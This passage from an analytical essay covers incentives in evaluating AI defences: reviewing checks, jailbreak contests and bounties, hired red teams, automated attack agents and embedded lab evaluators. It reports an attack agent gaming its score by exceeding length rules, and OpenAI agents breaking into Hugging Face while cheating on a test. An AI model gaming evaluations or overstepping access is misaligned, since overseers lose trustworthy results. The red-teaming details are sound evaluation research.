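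This error favours the defence, but researchers can make it without a motive and without noticing, even when they adapt ECSO's reference code faithfully, because that code has a single field for the prompt. Zhang, Guan and colleagues also read the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. They found the same kind of risk in how some of them store prompts, but no published figure that it had inflated. Another defence, SemanticSmooth, scored about the same whichever text it read. The team therefore claims to have found a hazard, confirmed only in its own ECSO results, and warns against applying its exact percentages elsewhere.

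Authors can fix this with little work by stating which text each part of the defence reads and counting the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals. They don't need to run anything again, because a guardrail replaces the model's answer with a fixed message that a program can search for. They should also report how many harmless requests the system refuses. In one of the study's set-ups, the configuration with the best safety figure refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

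### Checks that change the incentive

In the earlier model of how much effort authors put into an attack, rewarding visible effort favoured useless work over useful work unless reviewers could tell the two apart. Several common requirements have this problem. If reviewers ask for "several attacks", authors can run four versions of PGD. If they ask for an adaptive attack, authors can reuse one that broke somebody else's defence. Many of the groups behind the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had done this.

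The planted-example test is better because it measures what an attack can find. Four versions of PGD that fail for the same reason will all get a low score. The test will also reduce the temptation to attack weakly, as long as someone other than the authors sets its difficulty. A compulsory standard attack has a similar effect, since authors can no longer protect a paper by leaving that attack out. They may still not want to look for a better attack, and may use AutoAttack as an excuse to stop.

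Good checks help only if reviewers use them. The conference that accepted the 2023 defence accepted Sabre a year later, although both papers contained impossible figures and the relevant checks had been public since 2019. Carlini thinks the reviewers either couldn't do the work properly or had too much of it. We can't tell from these two papers how often reviewers miss such errors, because papers rejected for them rarely become public.

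Conferences could make the checks easier to apply. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines, including recent ones from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the security conference CCS. They argue that only one of the ten, whether a paper reports everything it should, is fairly easy for reviewers to verify before they have to decide. Judging whether the methods are sound takes expertise and time that reviewers may not have, and code that authors promise to release may turn out to be incomplete. This argument is about peer review in general and is not a measurement, but it fits the two IEEE S&P papers.

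Conferences could also turn technical checks into reporting requirements. They could require every paper on image defences to include accuracy at a shift of 0.5, the planted-example score next to the score for random guessing, and the AutoAttack result. A reviewer who knows nothing about gradients could then spot a missing figure, or a result of 60% where the limit on the form was about 10%.

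## Having someone else attack the defence

Reviewers can point out that an attack is weak, but the authors still run the attack and lose if it succeeds. A more direct remedy is to have the attack run by people who gain if it succeeds.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report faults in AI systems, classifies testers by their independence. First-party testers work for the developer, second-party testers are contractors, and third-party testers are independent. Most robustness figures in new defence papers come from first-party tests, while re-evaluations such as those by Tramèr's group are third-party.

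According to Longpre and colleagues, third-party testing involves more people and more kinds of expertise, responds faster to new problems and is free of conflicts of interest. The last claim is too strong, because people who publish attacks benefit from dramatic results, though this interest runs counter to that of the defence's authors.

An attacker who is independent of a defence's developer may have no reason to attack it. A developer who offers a reward for attacks on a product provides a reason, because the developer pays only if the attacker breaks the defence. An independent academic may have no such incentive. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, point out that researchers rarely see breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once. A defence that doesn't fit into such a paper may never face an outside attacker.

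| Arrangement | Who chooses the attacker | Who pays | What the attacker can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test | The developer | The developer | Everything | The developer |
| Hired red team | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the developer |
| Bounty | Anyone may try, or the developer invites people | The developer, for successes only | Usually what a customer sees | Depends on the bounty's rules |
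| Sponsored contest | Anyone who meets the organiser's rules may enter | The sponsors, often AI companies | A protected model in a simulated setting | Usually the organiser and sponsors |
| Independent re-evaluation | The attackers choose themselves | Their employers or funders | Published code, or what a customer sees | The attackers |

### Contests and bounties

A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each qualifying flaw, while a contest offers prizes for a limited time. Both pay attackers only if an attack works, which gives them the opposite incentive to the authors'.

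Gray Swan, the company whose contest drew 272,000 injection attempts, runs a contest platform called Arena. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that participants in the first contest, in September 2024, broke some open Chinese models within minutes. He said models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

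Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000 for prompt injections hidden in material that an assistant reads. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Gray Swan also helps AI companies test their models before release, so some of its customers have a stake in how hard the public contests are. The attackers want to succeed, but the organiser chooses the scenarios, the time limit and what counts as success.

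Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual protections. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so a company can learn that its safeguards failed without the public finding out.

Longpre and colleagues found that many bounty programmes cover ordinary security holes but exclude misuse and harmful content, which matter most here. They describe Anthropic's bounty for model safety as invite-only. They also compared 12 channels for reporting faults in AI systems and found that nine had a route to public disclosure and only three accepted anonymous reports.

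Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing assistants takes more technical skill than testing chatbots. Arena's most successful early participant was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking models. Its online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson says keeping them engaged takes a lot of work. If all of them competed for the $300,000, the average prize would be $20. With 500 entrants it would be $600, which is still little for someone who could work as a security consultant.

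The shortage of capable entrants matters most when nobody in a contest breaks the defence, because the sponsor may then present it as secure. Suppose half of all defences are breakable, and each capable entrant independently has a 1% chance of breaking a breakable one.

| Capable entrants | Chance that they break a breakable defence | Chance that an unbroken defence is breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 45% |
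| 100 | 63% | 27% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% |

If a contest has only 20 capable entrants, a defence that survives it is almost as likely to be breakable as it was before, even if thousands of other people took part. If the entrants all try the same few methods, their attempts aren't independent and the result is even weaker evidence. Hours of work are also a poor measure of how well a defence was tested. Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs, has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its title, but a reader would also need to know how many of the attackers had broken similar systems before, what they could see, and what they earned by succeeding.

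Contest organisers could secretly include a defence they know can be broken, to make the survival of another defence more informative. If nobody breaks the planted defence, the contest was too weak to test the other one.

### When a hired red team lacks motivation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one for a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm. The company's red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests, and the company plots how many requests each member gets fulfilled against the hours they spent. It then estimates how many would-be attackers would give up if it took that long.

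The argument fails if the red team doesn't try hard. Clymer and colleagues warn that the team's members may work for the company, own shares in it and want to avoid delaying a release. They may also get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

A contractor on a flat wage gains nothing from real effort if the company can't tell it from token effort. A bonus for finding a break can change that if it is large enough. In the earlier model of authors' effort, half of all defences were breakable, each week of effort had a cost of 0.25 and an even chance of finding a missed break, and publication was worth 10. With the same assumptions, the contractor's first week of effort is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than 1. After one week without success, another is worthwhile only if the bonus is more than 1.5. This threshold rises to 2.5 after two weeks and 4.5 after three, because each failure makes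 it less likely that there is anything to find. If the contractor also holds shares that would lose value after a break, the bonus has to cover that loss too.

Clymer and colleagues propose using two groups of attackers. The company hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them a wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk they reveal. It also runs a public bounty that pays only for fulfilled requests. To keep the contractors competing, the company drops those who do much worse than the others. The contractors should own no shares in the company and have nothing substantial to gain from the release.

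Competition works only if the contractors get different results. If nobody gets past the safeguards, all of them score zero, and the company can't tell whether they worked hard. They may also hide useful methods from each other to protect their rank. If participants in the public bounty find attacks that the contractors missed, the company learns that the contractors are underperforming. But the company still sets the bonus, and it has little reason to make it generous if it is eager to release its product. The safety case is hypothetical, so nobody has measured how well these incentives work.

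The scoring rules also affect how strong the safeguards look. Red-teamers who lose credit for each wrong submission will get fewer requests fulfilled than those who can keep trying. Clymer and colleagues choose to let red-teamers submit without a penalty, and say Anthropic did the same in a recent bounty. Attacks get even easier if red-teamers know the correct answer in advance, because they can see where the assistant went wrong. Clymer and colleagues also want red-teamers to have at least as much information and access as real attackers, and want the test requests hidden from the people who build the safeguards.

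### Automated attackers

Independent researchers often struggle even to run a published defence. For the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and spent a few hours trying to run the code for each. They succeeded with 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions.

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether a language model could break the defences by itself. The model received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within the permitted limit. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on the originals. Their best agent on real research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 defences. On 24 simplified defences from a training course, it broke 13, while an agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet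 broke 18.

Attacking each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, which is far less than an expert's time would cost. But the best agent got only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a standard form, and only 22 to produce the gradients that its attacks needed. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Authors testing a new defence already have working code, so they would avoid many of these failures. The agents also used models from early 2025, and newer models are much better at programming, so the success rates are probably out of date.

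*Claudini* (2026) describes a later system for attacking language models, in which an AI agent designs the program that searches for attack texts instead of writing them itself. The agent starts with more than 30 published attack methods and their results. It proposes a new method, runs it with a fixed amount of computing, studies the result and tries again, usually about 100 times.

The researchers first used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. They developed the attack on a single harmful request and tested it on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best new method succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 48% for the best existing one. The existing methods had scored better on the development request, so they seem to have been fitted too closely to it.

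In a second test, agents developed attacks on three unrelated models and then used them against MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The attacks had to make the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best new attacks succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best existing attack after extensive tuning.

Most of the new methods combined and tuned old ideas. The 100 trial attacks behind the 80% result together used about a third as much computing as one full attack in the final test, not counting the agent's own computing. On a processor that performs $3\times10^{14}$ operations a second, a full attack would take about 17 minutes. The work also needed little human effort, since the agents mostly worked unsupervised. However, the methods need the model's gradients, so outsiders can't use them directly on a commercial model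 whose parameters are secret.

Authors can still use such an agent too little or set it up badly. *Claudini* includes the following results for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The loss measures how far an attack is from producing the text the attacker wants, so a lower loss means a stronger attack.

| How the attack was produced | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strongest existing method, default settings | 3.78 |
| Existing methods, tuned by a conventional program | 1.70 |
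| Claude Opus 4.6, third version | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, starting with only GCG | 2.12 |
| GLM-5.1, a different agent, with all the existing methods | 1.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with all the existing methods, 82nd version | 0.12 |

An author who stopped at the third version would have a weaker attack than the strongest existing one, but could still truthfully report using an AI agent. Authors could also choose a weaker agent or give it fewer methods to start from. As with AutoAttack, they could publish whichever version of their defence resists the agent best.

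The agent may also game its score. In one run, after Claude ran out of legitimate improvements, it made the attack text longer than the rules allowed and searched for random starting values that happened to score well. This lowered the loss on the request used for development, but the attack did no better on new requests. An author who saw only the low loss might wrongly conclude that the defence had survived a very strong attack.

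A conference could avoid much of this by choosing the agent, the starting methods and the budget, and running the attack itself. *Claudini* argues that no robustness claim is credible unless the defence survives an attack of this kind, and calls this a minimum bar. Survival does not prove that a defence is robust, since the paper's agents produced almost no fundamentally new ideas and a person might find one.

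### What outsiders may see and publish at AI companies

AI companies also attack their own safeguards, and a bad result can delay a product. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. In September 2026, after this attack became public, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside a company with access similar to an employee's.

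Outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this comes too late to catch failures during development, such as the Hugging Face attack, and misses weaknesses in how a company monitors its models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

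Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that on 15 October the company began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest.

OpenAI named four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the work of two of them. The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

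| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
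| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, examining whether models undermine their developers' control | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Will share insights with the public |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyses models' internal workings during training | Will publish findings, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

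METR's work at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR has also tested the programs OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misbehaviour, and plans to do so again. Transluce examines OpenAI's tests as well as its models, so its work is the closest to checking whether authors attacked their own defence hard enough.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models at Anthropic, according to CNA. At OpenAI, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

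The companies have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says some of the information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, but the same details can be important for judging a risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

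Under these terms, readers of Apollo's report may have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, whereas they can check an attack on a published defence themselves.

By late November, critics were arguing that OpenAI had not kept its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages on Slack. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme fell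 short of employee-level access.

### Depending on the client

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason not to embarrass them. Losing access could hurt an evaluator the way losing a paper hurts researchers who propose a defence.

Outside evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. But Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to evaluate it, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose other income if it offends Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

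Conflicts of interest can be hard to judge from outside, as with Goodfire. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The report says Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable by other means. That suggests some independence, although Goodfire may still hope for another offer.

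Nonprofits that use their own funding avoid some of this pressure, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing such arrangements. These nonprofits still need the company's permission for access. An industry fund or a public body could pay evaluators and assign them to companies, so no company could replace an evaluator who found too many failures. It could also pay a bonus for each confirmed failure to give evaluators a reason to keep looking, though it would have to check their claims for exaggeration.

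The current programmes are voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links its evaluations to a White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies pledged to accept outside auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Even if an evaluator broke a safeguard and published the result, the company could still release the model.
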